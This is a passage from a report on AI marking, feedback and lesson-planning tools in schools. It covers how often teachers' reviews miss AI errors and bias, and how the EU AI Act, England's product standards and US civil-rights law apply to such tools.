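Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accept a harsh AI mark because harshness makes the system seem competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, since teachers rated the marker's competence only after choosing their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a human. The marks in the experiment also didn't affect any real students. But errors should be harder to see in real marking, which comes without a list of right and wrong answers. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers says that people tend to assume, without testing it, that human oversight works.

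Smaller studies suggest the problem isn't limited to marks. Kim, Park and Joung (2025), in *Exploring the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Math Education*, found that trainee teachers were very good at confirming correct ChatGPT maths problems but struggled to find and fix errors in faulty ones. The first result offers limited reassurance, because someone who approved every problem would also be right about all the correct ones.

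In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If a teacher checked 100 worksheets equally well and 10 contained an error, she would catch four or five of those, reject nine good worksheets, and approve about 87, of which five or six would still be wrong. The error rate would fall from 10% before her review to about 6.5% among the worksheets she approved.

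When reviewers make few edits, the material may be good or they may not have checked it closely. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of a lesson-planning tool in Indian schools, treats the fact that its reviewers made few edits as evidence that the plans were reliable. But the same reviewers said that the generated learning objectives were often superficial and needed extensive edits. Only a test using material with known errors can show how many errors a reviewer misses.

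People and AI may work better together when the person has read the student's work and the AI only makes suggestions. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course. Teaching assistants either wrote feedback on their own or saw AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or dismiss. Students revised their essays significantly better when their assistants saw the suggestions. The gains were larger where assistants adopted more suggestions, but adoption wasn't randomised, so those assistants may have differed in other ways. The trial measured the quality of revisions, not how many bad suggestions the assistants caught.

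### Why careful review still misses bias

As the behaviour plans showed, differences between groups appear only across many documents, and a teacher reviews one at a time.

Teachers may also share the bias, as New York area teachers' praise for badly written essays suggests. Tan and colleagues also cite research in which teachers expected less of English learners and students with learning disabilities. A teacher who expects little of a student has little reason to question a comment that reflects the same low expectations.

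Schools could keep the comments that teachers approve and compare them by student group at the end of each term. This would catch patterns in the final comments, including any that teachers added. It wouldn't establish the cause, since students' work also differs, but it would show the school which patterns to investigate.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these are systems intended to decide admission or assign students to schools, evaluate learning outcomes (including to steer a student's later learning), assess what level of education someone should get, or detect cheating in tests.

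A lesson-plan generator usually does none of these things, because it writes material for a class and doesn't assess students. A tool that marks essays does evaluate learning outcomes, so one company's platform could contain both kinds of tool. A tutor that adapted its teaching to a student's predicted score, as LearnLM did in the UK trial, would probably count as high-risk if a company sold it in the EU.

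The Act exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. Software that corrects the spelling in a teacher's own comments might qualify. According to EduVerse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended law, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

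Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't avoid the high-risk class by leaving the final mark to a teacher. Human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. It isn't binding, and the final version is due at the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

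Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. The Act also requires them to help the people who oversee a system stay aware that they may rely on it too much, though the Greek experiment suggests that this won't be easy.

AI markers in EU schools don't have to meet these duties until 2 December 2027. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

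The same amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, provides a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company could then use real student records, not only invented ones, to check whether its marker is harsher on students from one ethnic group.

Since 2 December, the Act's transparency rule has also applied to companies whose text generators were on the market before August 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator. They must mark the text as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The mark can show that a worksheet was AI-generated, but not whether it is accurate.

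The Act's high-risk list covers only some of the uses where researchers have found problems. It includes marking but not civics lesson plans that leave people out, and it seems to exclude most behaviour plans too.

### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out standards that AI products should meet before schools in England use them. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and updated them in January 2026. They are mainly for companies and aren't themselves law. In an answer to Parliament reported in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, the government said it encouraged companies to comply and was considering a consultation on a certification scheme.

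Some of the standards apply to tools for teachers as well as students. Companies should test a product with a diverse and realistic range of users, test each new version or model before release, and back their claims with robust evidence. The testing standard sets no limit on errors or on differences between groups, so a company can decide how much testing is enough.

Other standards cover only products that students use. These products should record prompts and replies, ask for a student's attempt before explaining, and show a full solution only after a real attempt. This would address skipped steps, the most common failure in EduWild. The examples given for the recording standard don't include lesson planners or marking tools, but a school would need records from such tools to compare feedback across groups.

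The Equality Act 2010 gives these standards some legal backing. It bans discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and state schools must also consider the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions. The ban includes indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages one group without good justification. A marking tool that penalised non-native phrasing in a history essay might therefore be indirectly discriminatory, even if nobody gave it the student's background.

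### US law and guidance

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's high-risk list, but older civil-rights laws apply to schools that receive federal money, as nearly all public schools do. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin. Title IX (1972) bans sex discrimination, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires schools to help students overcome language barriers. These laws don't mention AI, but a school's duties are the same whether a teacher or a chatbot drafted the material.

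The laws address deliberate discrimination better than the patterns that audits find. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals can't sue under Title VI over a neutral policy that has unequal effects. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcement against unequal effects a low priority.

Suppose a district's feedback tool reads students' race from school records and gives Black students less criticism of their arguments. Nobody in the district intended this, but the tool used race, and it is unclear how a court would rule. If the tool had responded only to dialect, a family would probably find it even harder to win a lawsuit.

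Federal guidance has mostly been about funding. In July 2025, the Department of Education told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI for teaching materials and tutoring if they followed existing law. More than half of the states have published their own guidance on AI in schools, much of it advisory, and Tennessee and Ohio require districts to adopt AI policies. Gallup's survey found that little of this had reached teachers by early 2026.
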